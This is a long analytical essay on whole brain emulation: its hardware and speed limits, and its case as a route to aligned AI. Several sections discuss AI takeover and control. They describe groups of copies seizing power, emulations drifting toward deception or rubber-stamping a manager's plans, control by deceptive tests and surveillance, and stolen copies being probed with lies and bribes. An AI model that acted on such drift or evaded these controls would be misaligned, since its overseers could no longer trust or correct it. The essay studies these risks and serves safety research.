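An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding 3 petabytes would take 37,500 chips and holding 5 petabytes would take 62,500. The 20,000 chips in the example can hold only 1.6 petabytes, so the builders would have to shrink the data by roughly half to two-thirds.

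Engineers could try to speed up an emulation by deleting its weakest synapses, but nobody has shown that a detailed brain simulation would still behave properly afterwards. Deletion seems especially risky for memory, because amnesic mice in an MIT study appeared to keep a memory in connections that had never grown stronger, and this method might remove such connections.

Feng and colleagues found a more effective way to save space. Their program stores a recipe for generating random synapses and recreates each synapse when a spike has to pass through it, which cut memory use to about 22% of the original in one test. This works because the synapses in their model are random and never change. Iris's synapses depend partly on what she has learned, so no short recipe could recreate them.

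If compression failed, the emulation would be more expensive but might be faster. With 50,000 chips, each would need less than 5 microseconds to update its neurons, so running at ten times real time would be possible in theory. The claim that this speed is impossible therefore depends on fitting the brain into only 20,000 chips.

At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, those 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour. An hour of the emulation's thought would cost $40,000 if it ran in real time, or $8,000 at five times real time. If an experienced professional costs $200 an hour, the emulation would cost 40 to 200 times as much for the same amount of thinking. Without compression, the rental would cost $75,000 to $125,000 per hour of running time.

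Chips will presumably get cheaper, and an emulation could need fewer of them if they were designed for the task. But the supply of chips, as well as their price, would limit the number of early emulations. Forty million H100s could run only 2,000 emulations of this kind, even if they did nothing else.

### Speeds measured so far

No large simulation of a human brain is known to have run in real time. In a study published in a journal in 2024, Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics chips. One second of brain time took 65 seconds when the neurons fired about seven times a second on average, and 118.8 seconds when they fired 30 times a second. The common figure of 1/120 of real time comes from the slower result. At these speeds, simulating a ten-minute conversation would take about 11 to 20 hours.

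A faithful emulation would have to compute much more than the model did. The model used simple neurons and fewer than a third of the brain's synapses, and it left out learning and the time spikes take to travel. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), an earlier account of the same platform, says that no existing technology could simulate nearly a whole human brain with realistic structure faster than real time.

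Simulating biological detail takes a lot of computing power. Feng and colleagues describe a 2025 simulation of the mouse cortex that used 145,728 nodes of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku for nine million detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses. That is about 62 neurons per node, whereas Lu and colleagues' model averaged six million simple neurons per graphics chip. The machines are very different, so the ratio isn't an exact measure of how much computing power the detail requires, but records for the number of neurons simulated are a poor guide to how fast a detailed emulation would run.

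Simulations of small neural networks already run much faster than real time. Senk and colleagues review competing efforts to simulate the circuit beneath one square millimetre of cortex, which has roughly 100,000 neurons and a billion synapses. In 2014, simulating one second of its activity took several minutes. *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (2021) dates the first real-time run to 2019, on neuromorphic (brain-inspired) hardware.

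| Simulation | Hardware | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|
| Human scale, Lu and colleagues | 14,012 graphics chips | 1/119 to 1/65 |
| 1 mm² of cortex, 2018 | SpiNNaker, a neuromorphic system | 1/20 |
| 1 mm² of cortex, 2019 | SpiNNaker, with improved software | 1 |
| 1 mm² of cortex, 2023 | One graphics card | 3.7 |
| 1 mm² of cortex, 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 reconfigurable chips | 20 |

Buying more of the same hardware would not necessarily let a whole brain run 20 times faster than life. Holding 86 billion neurons would take about 860,000 copies of neuroAIx, or 30 million chips, and these would have to exchange spikes over much greater distances. However, large networks are less densely connected than this small patch of cortex, so they are easier to simulate for their size.

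The benchmark also allows shortcuts that would ruin an emulation. A simulation counts as accurate if it matches certain statistics of the firing. Giving every synapse in a group the same strength greatly reduces the data a computer has to fetch, and Senk and colleagues report that it hardly changes those statistics. If a builder did this in an emulation of Iris's brain, the firing might look normal even though much of what she had learned was gone.

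BrainScaleS, another neuromorphic system, uses circuits that physically imitate neurons instead of calculating each step of their activity. The circuits' voltages rise and fall as a neuron's would, but much faster, so small networks run faster than biological ones. Each silicon wafer holds 384 chips and the connections that carry spikes between them. This approach would be harder to use for an emulation, because the builders would have to know which features of a neuron to include before they made the chip.

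A faster emulation also needs more power. Senk and colleagues list neuroAIx as using 0.048 millionths of a joule each time a spike activates a synapse. If neurons fired once a second on average, a whole-brain emulation running in real time at that efficiency would use about 8 megawatts, compared with about 20 watts for a living brain. It would use 160 megawatts at 20 times real time, and 8 trillion watts at a million times, more than twice the average output of all the world's power stations.

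Hanson expects future emulations to run on reversible circuits, which recover most of the energy that ordinary circuits lose as heat, and to use much less energy than a brain at the same speed. If he is wrong, running an emulation at his upper speed limit would be far too expensive, even if the circuits were fast enough.

### Whether a faster Iris would think the same thoughts

Suppose charge leaks out of one of Iris's neurons over 20 milliseconds, and a spike from another part of her brain takes 5 milliseconds to reach it. In an emulation running at ten times real time, the charge leaks away in 2 milliseconds and the spike arrives in half a millisecond. All the intervals shrink in the same proportion, so signals that would have arrived together at a neuron in her brain also arrive together in the emulation.

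If x(t) is the state of Iris's brain at time t, a perfect emulation running k times as fast is in state x(kt) at time t. It passes through the same states in the same order, but sooner. This needs no special effort on an ordinary computer, because the program advances the model's time by 0.1 milliseconds at each step, whether the step takes ten microseconds or ten hours to compute, and none of the equations depends on real time.

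If understanding depends on how states cause one another, it shouldn't matter how quickly they do so. An emulation that took two minutes to simulate each second could still realise that the key was in the teapot. Without access to a clock or the outside world, it couldn't tell how fast it was running.

Changing the speed of only some parts, however, would make the emulation a damaged copy of Iris. If engineers made the neurons ten times faster but left the travel time of spikes at 5 milliseconds, the delay would have the same effect as a 50-millisecond delay in the living brain. Many synapses strengthen or weaken depending on which of the two neurons they connect fires first, so the emulation could learn the wrong things.

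The outside world can cause a similar problem, because a brain's next state also depends on its inputs. The emulation would have exactly the thoughts Iris would have had only if its inputs sped up by the same factor as the emulation. That is possible in a virtual world, but in a real kitchen, a three-minute wait for a kettle to boil would seem like half an hour to an emulation running at ten times real time.

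A robotic body would cause more trouble than a slow kettle, because Iris learned to move her hand by watching and feeling it move and correcting it as she went. If the robot's sensors took a tenth of a second to report back, the delay would seem like a second to an emulation running ten times faster than a brain. The emulation would probably keep overcorrecting, as people do with a shower that responds slowly to the tap. A camera that takes 60 pictures a second would supply only six for each second the emulation experienced, so smooth movement would look jerky.

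Hanson proposes giving fast emulations smaller bodies, since short limbs naturally swing faster than long ones. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed would need a body about a millimetre tall, and at that size gravity would feel weak and the wind strong. In his scenario, most emulations work in virtual offices instead.

Hanson calculates that kilo-ems can meet comfortably only if they are within 15 kilometres of each other. Light takes a ten-thousandth of a second to make that round trip, which a kilo-em would experience as a tenth of a second, close to the fastest human reaction time.

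A kilo-em, an emulation running 1,000 times faster than a human brain, would find conversation with ordinary people almost impossible, because a five-second sentence would seem to it to last 83 minutes. It could slow down for the conversation, but it would lose its speed advantage until the conversation ended. If it didn't slow down, it would spend long periods alone, which might change its character.

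### How much sooner the work would finish

Suppose Iris's emulation sets out to design a better battery. At human speed, the project would take 100 working days, with 80 for thinking and 20 for tests that can't be sped up. At ten times human speed, the thinking takes eight days and the tests still take 20. The project therefore takes 28 days, which is only about 3.6 times as fast.

If p is the share of the original time spent thinking and k is the speed-up factor for thought, then

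project speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. As k grows, p/k approaches zero, and the project speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p). When 80% of the work is thinking, no emulation could speed up the project more than fivefold, because the tests alone take 20 days.

| Share of project spent thinking | Thought 5 times faster | 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Upper limit |
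|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 95% | 4.2 | 6.9 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 99% | 4.8 | 9.2 | 91.0 | 100 |

Bostrom's fast thinker does best in the bottom row. A doctoral thesis in pure mathematics might take an afternoon, but a thesis that depends on raising mice for two years would still take more than two years. Work that seems to be all thinking often includes some waiting, such as for a computer to finish a long calculation. Emulations doing AI safety research would face the same limit if they had to wait for AI systems to finish training.

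The formula treats p as fixed, which may be too pessimistic. With more time to think, Iris's emulation might replace ten of the 20 days of testing with calculation. At ten times human speed, it could do twice as much thinking as before and still finish in 26 days. But fast thinkers might also use up their good ideas and need new data sooner, and so spend more of the project waiting.

At five times human speed, the thinking would take 16 working days and the whole project 36. Running the emulation for eight hours on each of those 16 days, at $40,000 an hour, would cost about $5.1 million. An experienced engineer at $200 an hour would do the same thinking for $128,000. The company would be paying about $5 million more to finish 64 working days earlier, which might be reasonable for a vaccine in a pandemic but probably not for a battery.

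The emulation should also pause during the tests unless it has other work to do, because at ten times human speed the 20 working days of testing would seem to it like 200.

### One fast emulation or many copies

Instead of running one emulation of Iris ten times faster, the company could run ten copies in real time. If the thinking divides evenly into ten independent parts, the copies would finish it just as quickly. But if each day's idea depends on the one before, nine of the copies would have nothing useful to do.

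*Superintelligence 5*, a discussion of Bostrom's book, illustrates the difference with an internet search for a fact. A person who ran ten times faster would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately would find it only a bit sooner than one. According to the discussion, a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable group at anything the group can do. A group of different people has the advantage of varied knowledge and approaches, but ten copies of Iris would all start with the same knowledge and any mistakes in it, such as a misremembered melting point for lithium.

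The fast emulation also never has to explain its work to the others. Hanson expects managers and programmers to run especially fast, because their jobs involve many connected decisions that are hard to divide. He expects short-lived copies to do most other work, starting at the beginning of a working day and stopping or retiring by the end.

Hanson thinks the cost of an emulation would be roughly proportional to its speed over a very wide range, so one running at ten times human speed would cost about as much as ten running at human speed. He therefore doubts that speed alone would make an economy grow much faster. A forecast with a million researchers, each running a million times faster than a human, would have to include enough hardware to run a trillion emulations at human speed.

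Feng and colleagues' results give his assumption some support, at least over a small range. Their whole-brain model ran about 3.8 times faster on four times as many nodes. A model half the size ran only about 5.7 times faster on eight times as many nodes, because the computing now finished before the communication did.

When memory is the limit, running one emulation faster can be cheaper than running more copies. In the design with 20,000 chips, one emulation could in principle run at five times real time without extra hardware, because it would use the same stored synapses more often. Five copies each learning different things would need five sets of synapses and 100,000 chips. Up to the design's maximum speed, a company would do better to run one emulation faster, unless the work needed several people. Beyond that speed, it would have to pay for more chips either way.

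Unlike faster thinking, copies might also shorten the battery tests, which are the slow part of the project. If the tests don't depend on one another, ten copies in ten laboratories could finish 20 days of testing in two. But ordinary technicians could run the extra laboratories too, for much less than $40,000 an hour each.

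## The case for emulation as a route to aligned AI

Suppose the company asked Iris's emulation to do something harder than design a battery, such as help build a powerful AI system that reliably does what people want. One obstacle is that nobody knows how to write down what people want. If a hospital told an AI system to minimise its patients' pain, the system could succeed by keeping them all unconscious. Its makers could add a rule against that, and another against discharging anyone who complains, but they couldn't list in advance everything a decent person would refuse to do.

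Iris has no such list either, but she would see at once that permanent sedation is a terrible idea. A faithful emulation of her would see it too, because the builders would have copied whatever in her brain leads her to that judgement. People who favour emulation as a route to aligned AI mainly argue that an emulation would already have human values, so nobody would have to specify them.

### Values that come with the brain

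Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, says that emulations "have our values". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking.) The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes early-stage technologies, has held workshops on the idea. Its *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the report of a meeting that Allison Duettmann and Anders Sandberg chaired near Oxford, describes emulation as a possible source of software that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". At the next year's workshop, which they also chaired, Maria Avramidou argued that builders would not have to specify an emulation's initial values, according to Rao's *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024).

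Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, compares three routes to AGI: writing it from scratch, borrowing some features of the brain's design, and emulating a particular person. Engineers who wrote it from scratch would have to work out how to give a system any chosen set of values and how to express values such as fairness in terms the system could use.

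Eth expects safety to follow a J-shaped curve as designs become more like the brain. Safety falls at first because brain-like systems are messier and harder to align with chosen values, and it rises again only when the design is close enough to a real person's brain to include that person's compassion. This follows Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* that AI based loosely on the brain is more dangerous than either whole-brain emulation or AI that isn't modeled on the brain. The curve comes from reasoning rather than measurement, so builders can't use it to work out how closely a design must match a person's brain to be safe.

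Emulated people would also be familiar. Eth points out that psychologists and psychiatrists already know something about spotting antisocial tendencies, and that brains tolerate small faults. Salamon adds that researchers could design many safety precautions before the technology existed, because they would know roughly what sort of minds to expect. But we would know emulated people the way we know other people, from the outside. Builders who copied Iris's brain without decoding it could not find her sense of fairness in the scan, just as they could not find the storeroom code.

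The argument therefore replaces the philosophical problem of defining fairness with the neuroscientific problem of copying whatever makes Iris fair. Nobody has yet shown that an emulation of even a fly has kept a preference the fly had learned.

An emulation could also have human values without being aligned. An aligned AI system acts on the goals its makers or users intend, whereas an emulation of Iris would act on Iris's goals. It might refuse an assignment or favour her sister. Participants at the 2024 workshop listed "solves alignment" as a benefit of high-fidelity emulation, on the grounds that sufficiently faithful emulations of humans would be aligned with humans, but humans are often not aligned with one another. A more modest claim is that an emulation would start within the range of human values. That range includes the values of some terrible people, but it excludes most of the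 goals that a badly specified AI system might pursue.

### What each use would require

Supporters have suggested three quite different uses for an emulation. The third has a modest version and an ambitious one.

| Use | Does anyone have to run the emulation? | How long must it learn as a person would? |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of trusted researchers work on alignment | Yes, in large numbers or at high speed | From a day to many years, depending on how often the copies restart |
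| One emulation enhances itself beyond human ability | Yes | Indefinitely, and through every modification |
| An emulation judges plans as a sample of human opinion | Yes, briefly | Not at all |
| An AI system's goal is whatever the emulation would conclude after long reflection | Not necessarily | For centuries, within the calculation that defines the goal |

### Copies of a trusted researcher

Salamon imagines a race to develop advanced AI in which one side is four years ahead, as she says the United States was with the atomic bomb. If the leader could run emulated researchers at 1,000 times human speed, they would have 4,000 years to design safety measures before the other side caught up. But if a fifth of their work consisted of experiments they couldn't speed up, such as training AI systems, they would make only about 20 years' worth of progress in those four years, which would still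 be a valuable lead.

Salamon's other suggestions depend on technicians being able to save and restart software. They could test one emulated researcher repeatedly from the same starting point, learn how she behaves in a carefully designed role, and then use copies of her only in that role. Salamon compares this to the panopticon, a prison designed for constant surveillance, and accepts that moral objections might rule it out. She also points out that emulations would speed up along with computers, so the AI programs they were studying would not seem to them to run faster as hardware improved. This would make the programs easier to monitor.

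Emulations could also teach AI systems what people value. Some systems learn this from human feedback, but people can give only a limited amount each day. Eth suggests that fast emulations could provide much more.

He argues that if a highly capable team of emulations could not create safe AGI, ordinary people would be even less likely to succeed. This is a reason to prefer emulated researchers, but not to expect them to succeed, especially if they are all copies of one person with the same blind spots.

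### Enhancing one person

*Superintelligence* and much of the later discussion assume that people might improve an emulation as well as run it. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* opposes most work towards emulation because of what partly successful projects might make possible. It is more hopeful about complete success, because an emulated person could modify themselves to become more intelligent and might then be able to stop unaligned AI from wiping out humanity.

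The functionalist case for copying a brain does not extend to enhancing it, because most enhancements would work by changing the brain's organisation. Salamon warns that edited brains could quickly become inhuman.

Wiley (2019), in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, reports a similar worry from Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of Skype and of several organisations concerned with AI risk. Tallinn suggested there might be an "uncanny valley" of highly capable emulations that are not quite human, and that an emulation might gain some advantage by giving up part of its humanity. At the same workshop, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel said he thought emulation was a terrible way to develop self-improving AI and that engineers would do better to design it themselves.

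Eth replies that emulations would not want to turn themselves into people they didn't want to be. But they might do so by accident. Suppose each edit has a 1% chance of damaging Iris's values. After 100 edits, the chance that her values are still intact is about 37%. If engineers save a copy before each edit, test the result, and catch nine out of ten harmful edits, the chance rises to about 90%.

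The unedited copy would be a natural judge because it would still have Iris's original values. But if the edits worked, it would gradually lose the ability to follow the edited copy's reasoning.

### A definition of good judgement

The modest version of the third use is to treat an emulation as a sample of human opinion. Engineers could describe a plan that an AI system had proposed and ask the emulation whether it would accept the plan. They could put each of 1,000 questions to a separate copy, with every copy starting in exactly the same state, or word one question ten ways to see whether the wording changed the answer. Iris herself would get tired, and her answer to one question would affect how she heard the next. Even an emulation with fixed synapses might be good enough for this use.

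The ambitious version uses an approach called indirect normativity. Instead of listing an AI system's values, its designers describe a process that would identify them, such as asking what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions, in the definition given by Pablo, in *Indirect normativity*. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a precise version (Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*). Based on the summary in *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, it works roughly like this:

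1. Make a mathematical model of one human brain.
2. Specify an environment in which that brain would spend centuries thinking about what is good.
3. Let U be the utility function it would eventually choose, meaning a rule that gives every possible outcome a score.
4. Give the AI system the goal of making U as high as possible.

Nobody has to run the centuries of thought to learn something about U. The summary compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but far too large to find by counting. Mathematicians still know a lot about that number, including that about one in every 9 × 10^29 whole numbers below the limit is prime. Similarly, an AI system might be unable to calculate U, yet be almost certain that someone like Iris would give a very low score to a world in which everyone was dead.

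Christiano did not think this adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. He claimed only that, as far as he knew, it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

His proposal did not require a brain scan. According to a comment in *Human minds are fragile*, one of its main ideas was to put a person in a box, record what went in and what came out, and use the simplest model that fitted the record. Christiano later considered this idea mostly superseded. Such a model would have the same weakness as the language model trained on a diary, and almost all the questions that came up in centuries of reflection would fall outside the record. A faithful emulation would be a better starting point.

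*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that Christiano formalised a way to hand the problem to emulated humans but did not solve it. That is true, but handing over a problem can be sensible if the people who receive it have centuries to work on it and we don't.

More seriously, the answer may depend on the environment in the second step. One participant in the discussion *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart* worries that people's moral views depend heavily on their surroundings, including the kinds of status they compete for. If Iris would reach one conclusion alone in a library and another in a busy town, whoever designed the environment would partly choose the values. Using a group of people from different cultures, as Eth suggests, would make the result depend less on one person's quirks, but someone would still have to decide where they lived and how they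 argued.

### If emulations feel nothing

Research by copies would still work if emulations behaved like people but were not conscious, because a proof can be valid even if its author felt nothing while writing it. *David Chalmers’ “The Singularity”* describes how Chalmers similarly measures AI by its behaviour, which lets him set aside Searle's and Block's doubts about whether an emulation has a mind. The other two uses also depend on what an emulation would do or conclude. The hospital needs the emulation to reject the plan to sedate everyone, whether or not it feels sympathy for the patients.

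Participants at the 2024 workshop listed protection from gamma-ray bursts among the benefits of emulation, presumably because software could survive a disaster that killed every biological human. If emulations are not conscious, the survivors might keep records and run laboratories without experiencing anything. On the view that only conscious beings have lives that matter for their own sake, their survival would then have no value in itself. Robert Long, who studies the welfare of AI systems, suggested at the 2023 workshop that consciousness may not be the only thing that matters morally, although he also thought that emulations could be considered conscious.

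If emulations are conscious, the safety methods may be morally wrong. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company that tests an emulation called Emma by tricking her into believing she has escaped. When she makes a choice the company dislikes, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tests her again. Bradley and Saad identify ten ethical challenges to treating her like this, and argue that developers should delay creating such beings until they have resolved these challenges.

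Several of these methods resemble those that make copies attractive to Salamon. If Searle is right that emulations aren't conscious, and only conscious beings can be wronged, the company could restart Iris's emulation every morning without wronging anyone. A functionalist who thinks the emulation is as conscious as Iris would say the company needs a very good reason to do this even once.

Emma's makers begin with averages from thousands of brain scans and adjust her until she can think coherently. Nobody ever had the brain she ends up with, so the argument from inherited values applies much less clearly to her than to a faithful emulation of Iris.

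### If the words stay and the meaning changes

Suppose Iris wants everyone to have clean water, and her emulation spends ten years working in a virtual world. Some externalists would expect its word "water" to gradually come to refer to the simulated liquid there. If so, the emulation might still sincerely say that everyone should have clean water, but clean virtual water for everyone would now satisfy its wish, even if real rivers were poisoned.

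A change in what an emulation's words refer to differs from a change in its values. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, warns in a list of considerations adapted from *Superintelligence* that human motives might not last in a strange digital environment. Avramidou also expects an emulation's values to depend on its environment, though she says people could shape that environment for good ends. Testers could find out whether the emulation had stopped caring about clean water by asking it, but if only what its words refer to had changed, it would give the same answers as before.

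For emulations working as researchers, the company may be able to solve this simply by telling them that their world is virtual and keeping them in regular contact with people on Earth, so that they keep using "water" as other English speakers do. Some moral words may also be less vulnerable to a change in meaning. If the emulation still refused to do anything it called "cruel", and criticised others for doing it, we would have good reason to think it meant what we mean by the word, even if it meant something different by "water".

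Christiano's proposal makes contact with reality harder. The person in the definition would spend centuries in an imaginary environment and then have to score outcomes in a real world she knew only from memory or records. She could avoid confusion if she knew where she was, but the AI system would still have to interpret her conclusions correctly.

### If judgement drifts while memory survives

An emulation with slightly wrong update rules could keep its memories intact and still become a bad judge. Suppose its synapses respond a little too strongly to disapproval. Whenever a manager objects to one of its safety warnings, it becomes slightly less willing to give the next one. A year later, it approves everything the manager proposes. A test of its private memories would not reveal the problem, because it would still remember details such as a storeroom code.

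Builders could cause this kind of drift by using machine learning to fill gaps in their knowledge of the brain. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes an emulation that is just like a person for 30 seconds, then slowly diverges because its learning rules work as well as a human's but are not the same. Training can make a component useful without making it human, and the argument from inherited values applies only to the parts the builders copied.

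Restarting the emulation from its saved state every morning would limit the accumulated error to a day's worth, but each copy would have to rely on notes to know what earlier copies had done. That might be enough for checking proofs or judging plans, but it would work much less well for research that depends on years of growing insight. Restarting would not help at all with indirect normativity, where centuries of slightly wrong learning would separate Iris's present values from the utility function that the AI system was supposed to follow.

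### Why emulation would not be the last step

Salamon and Shulman do not think a world of emulations would be stable. If human researchers can design AGI, emulated researchers can design it faster. People would also experiment with variations on emulated brains and copy the ones that worked best. A large group of copies of one person might try to take over. Even without a takeover, competition could gradually eliminate values that didn't help anyone compete.

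Salamon lists four outcomes she thinks would be stable: totalitarianism, human extinction, a controlled intelligence explosion, and an uncontrolled one. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems rapidly improve themselves. She considers both the present situation and a world with emulations unstable, so for her the choice is between two unstable starting points. She thinks emulation would probably improve the odds of a good outcome, but is much less certain that anyone could make it arrive before other kinds of AGI.

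Eth attributes to Bostrom the objection that developing emulation first would mean two dangerous transitions instead of one. Humanity would have to survive the arrival of emulations, and later the arrival of a more powerful AI built from scratch. Let *e* be the chance of disaster in the first transition, *a* the chance of disaster in the second if emulations are there to help, and *d* the chance of disaster if people build the powerful AI without them. Emulation first is safer only if

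(1 − e)(1 − a) > 1 − d.

Suppose, for illustration, that *d* is 30%. If the arrival of emulations carries a 5% risk, they would have to reduce the later risk from 30% to below about 26% to be worthwhile. If their arrival carries a 20% risk, they would have to reduce the later risk to below 12.5%.

Eth expects *e* to be low, because billions of people already have human-level intelligence and none of them has taken over the world. He expects *a* to be well below *d*, because emulated researchers would think faster than biological ones and could be more capable. These two expectations are in tension. One emulation running at human speed would be fairly easy to stop, but it would add little to alignment research. Thousands of fast copies could do far more to make the later AI safe, but they would also be far harder to stop if they pursued other goals.

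## Whether an emulated person would stay trustworthy

Iris has never misused the storeroom code, so her employers might trust an emulation of her with something more important. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, argues that the safety case for emulation is weak because a human is not obviously more trustworthy than a well-tested AI system, and because even a perfect emulation might not stay trustworthy in circumstances no human has faced.

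### Power without company

Everyone who vouches for Iris has known her only while colleagues could report her, friends could drop her and a court could punish her. An emulation of her that could copy itself and think faster than its supervisors would have much less to fear. Her good record is therefore weaker evidence of how the emulation would behave than of how she behaves under ordinary constraints.

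The emulation would also lose much of the company that keeps people sensible. If it ran at five times human speed and its supervisors went home from Friday evening until Monday morning, those 60 hours would seem to it like twelve and a half days. If it came up with a grand plan on the first day, no friend or relative would be there to tell it the plan was foolish.

Choosing the right person to emulate would help, but there may be few candidates. Scanning destroys the brain, so the volunteers would be unusual people. Some would be dying, and others might badly want what an emulation could have, including power. Someone who wanted power would have a good reason to hide it from the psychologists who screened the volunteers.

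One reply is that institutions rarely depend on people being perfectly good. A bank that requires two signatures for a large payment doesn't have to trust either employee completely. A company could give the emulation a narrow job, keep it off the internet and have people check its work. This reply is good if the emulation only judges plans or helps with research that people can follow. It is much weaker if a thousand copies produce more research than anyone can read, and it fails if the plan is to enhance one emulation until nobody else can check its reasoning.

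### Small errors and changes of character

The memo compares an emulation with slightly wrong update rules to a person whose brain chemistry has changed. SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant, alter how people process emotions. Benzodiazepines, a group of sedatives, make it harder to form new memories, and lack of sleep disrupts the process that makes memories last. The memo also says that a gene variant that changes one amino acid in the enzyme COMT measurably affects a person's style of thinking.

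In each case, a small molecular change affects the mind, and standard models of learning have no inputs for most of the molecules involved. According to the memo, a slightly inaccurate emulation would probably resemble someone after long exposure to a drug. It would be recognisably the same person, but would learn differently and might have a different temperament. Errors could also push the simulated brain into states that no living brain could reach.

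These examples show that character is sensitive to chemistry, but not that small changes make people untrustworthy. Millions of people take antidepressants and still keep their promises. Many healthy people carry each version of the COMT gene, so a person with one version is not a damaged copy of a person with the other. Fatigue is more likely to make a doctor misread a chart than steal from patients.

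But the comparison may also be too reassuring, because familiar drugs and common gene variants are a biased sample of the ways a brain's chemistry can change. Regulators approve a drug only after trials and would reject one that regularly made people cruel, and gene variants that badly disrupt the brain tend to stay rare. Errors in an emulation's software would not have been filtered in either way.

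Defenders of emulation can point out that people remain themselves through much larger changes, including adolescence, grief and serious illness. Patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. The memo cites such patients as evidence that the brain's moment-to-moment signalling is robust, unlike its learning. But some people with frontal lobe damage keep their memories and intelligence and still become impulsive or callous. So we have some reason to expect a slightly flawed emulation to talk and reason like Iris, but much less reason to expect it to keep all her scruples.

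It also matters whether the errors all point the same way. Suppose each day's learning leaves the emulation 0.2% less reluctant to deceive people. After a month, its reluctance would be about 6% weaker, which testers might mistake for a passing mood. After a year, it would be less than half its original strength. If the daily errors were the same size but equally likely to go in either direction, they would mostly cancel out, and the typical change after a year would be only about 4%. A wrong learning rule is more likely to cause drift in one direction, because it produces the same error every day.

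### Filling the gaps with machine learning

If builders can't measure some part of the brain, they might train a substitute. They would put an adjustable component in its place, run the model, and change the component's settings until the whole system worked well. Builders can easily reward a model for solving problems, but they have no comparable measure of whether it solves them as Iris would.

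Some of the fly-vision networks tracked motion about equally well even though their cells responded differently. If several settings can do the same job in a small part of a fly's brain, many more could probably do the job of a missing part of Iris's. If that part contributes to her unease about lying, a substitute that produced no unease might do just as well on a reasoning test, or slightly better if her scruples slow her down.

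An emulation that uses substitutes for the brain's learning rules might seem human for half a minute and then stop behaving like a person. Training it to imitate people might not prevent this, since a system can match human behaviour in familiar situations but generalise quite differently in new ones.

Training the substitute on measurements of human neurons would be better than training it on performance. If it correctly predicted how real synapses change over a day, builders would have some evidence that they had found the human rule rather than just a useful one. The work on teacher and student networks is encouraging, but it relied on recordings of activity, and measurements of how human synapses change over days are much harder to obtain.

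Builders should at least record which parts of the emulation they copied, which they fitted to human data and which they trained for performance. If nearly all the parts trained for performance controlled balance and breathing, there would be less reason to worry about the emulation's honesty.

### Copies that act as one

Suppose the company starts a copy of Iris's emulation each morning and deletes it each evening. Some emulated people would think of the deletion as death, others as forgetting a dull day, since an almost identical copy would survive. Employers would probably prefer the second group, and they could run as many copies of their favourites as they could afford.

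*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) argues that pressures on related copies would favour superorganisms, groups of emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman compared such groups to social insects. In their LessWrong encyclopedia entry on the subject, Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala attribute most of a superorganism's advantages to the ease of duplicating emulations and preserving individuals with useful traits.

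Biologists often explain sacrifice among relatives with Hamilton's rule. Natural selection favours a sacrifice if

r × b > c,

where c is the cost to the individual who makes it, b is the benefit to a relative, and r is how closely the two are related. For full siblings, r is one half. For exact copies it would be 1, so a sacrifice would pay whenever the other copies gained more than the individual lost.

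Employers' choices could change a population of emulations much as natural selection would, even though emulations would not reproduce through genes. Suppose 1% of emulated workers are willing to be deleted for the good of their group, and their number grows 10% faster each month than the number of reluctant workers. After about four years, the willing would make up half the workforce. The population would have changed without anyone deciding that it should, and without any individual becoming less trustworthy.

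Shulman thinks that superorganisms' abilities and internal coordination could increase the risk that they override human values, but could also help solve global coordination problems. If two rival governments each used copies of Iris to monitor an arms treaty, the copies might easily believe one another, but the governments might worry that the copies were more loyal to each other than to either country. In the blog post *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson describes Shulman's paper as an additional argument for the view that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world.

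Copies also make poor safeguards against one another. Suppose a dangerous experiment needs three approvals, and each reviewer has a 1% chance of wrongly approving it. If the reviewers are three different people whose mistakes are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a million. If they are three copies of Iris who start in the same state and see the same evidence, that chance could be close to 1%. Letting the copies live different lives first would help a little, but choosing three different people would help more.

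A saved copy also creates a security problem. Thieves could try a thousand lies or bribes on a stolen copy, restarting it after each failure, and then use whatever worked on the copy the company trusts. Early emulations would be difficult to steal and use, since sending three petabytes over a 10-gigabit connection would take about four weeks and running the emulation would take tens of thousands of chips, but a government could manage both. If governments expected such thefts, or feared that a rival would soon have thousands of emulated weapons designers, they might attack computer centres.

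### When safety measures wrong the emulation

A company could reduce many of these risks by secretly testing the emulation, watching its thoughts and editing whatever the company disliked. Most of us would be horrified if someone did this to Iris. Bradley and Saad argue that aligning any AI system with moral standing could easily wrong it, and their story about Emma illustrates ten ways this could happen.

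| Possible wrong | What the company does to Emma |
|---|---|
| Creation | Makes her to be useful, knowing how much the process will harm her |
| Destruction | Deletes whole copies, including early ones that threatened nobody |
| Suffering | Uses stress and fear to stop unwanted thoughts, and tests her with betrayal and bereavement |
| Deception | Makes her believe that she has escaped or that testing is over |
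| Brainwashing | Deletes beliefs such as that humans should not dominate AI systems |
| Surveillance | Monitors her thoughts, usually without telling her |
| Exploitation | Sells her work without paying her or getting her free consent |
| Confinement | Keeps her in secure virtual environments and blocks her attempts to leave |
| Stunting | Limits her ability to improve herself or change her values |
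| Disenfranchisement | Denies her a vote, property and a say in the rules she lives under |

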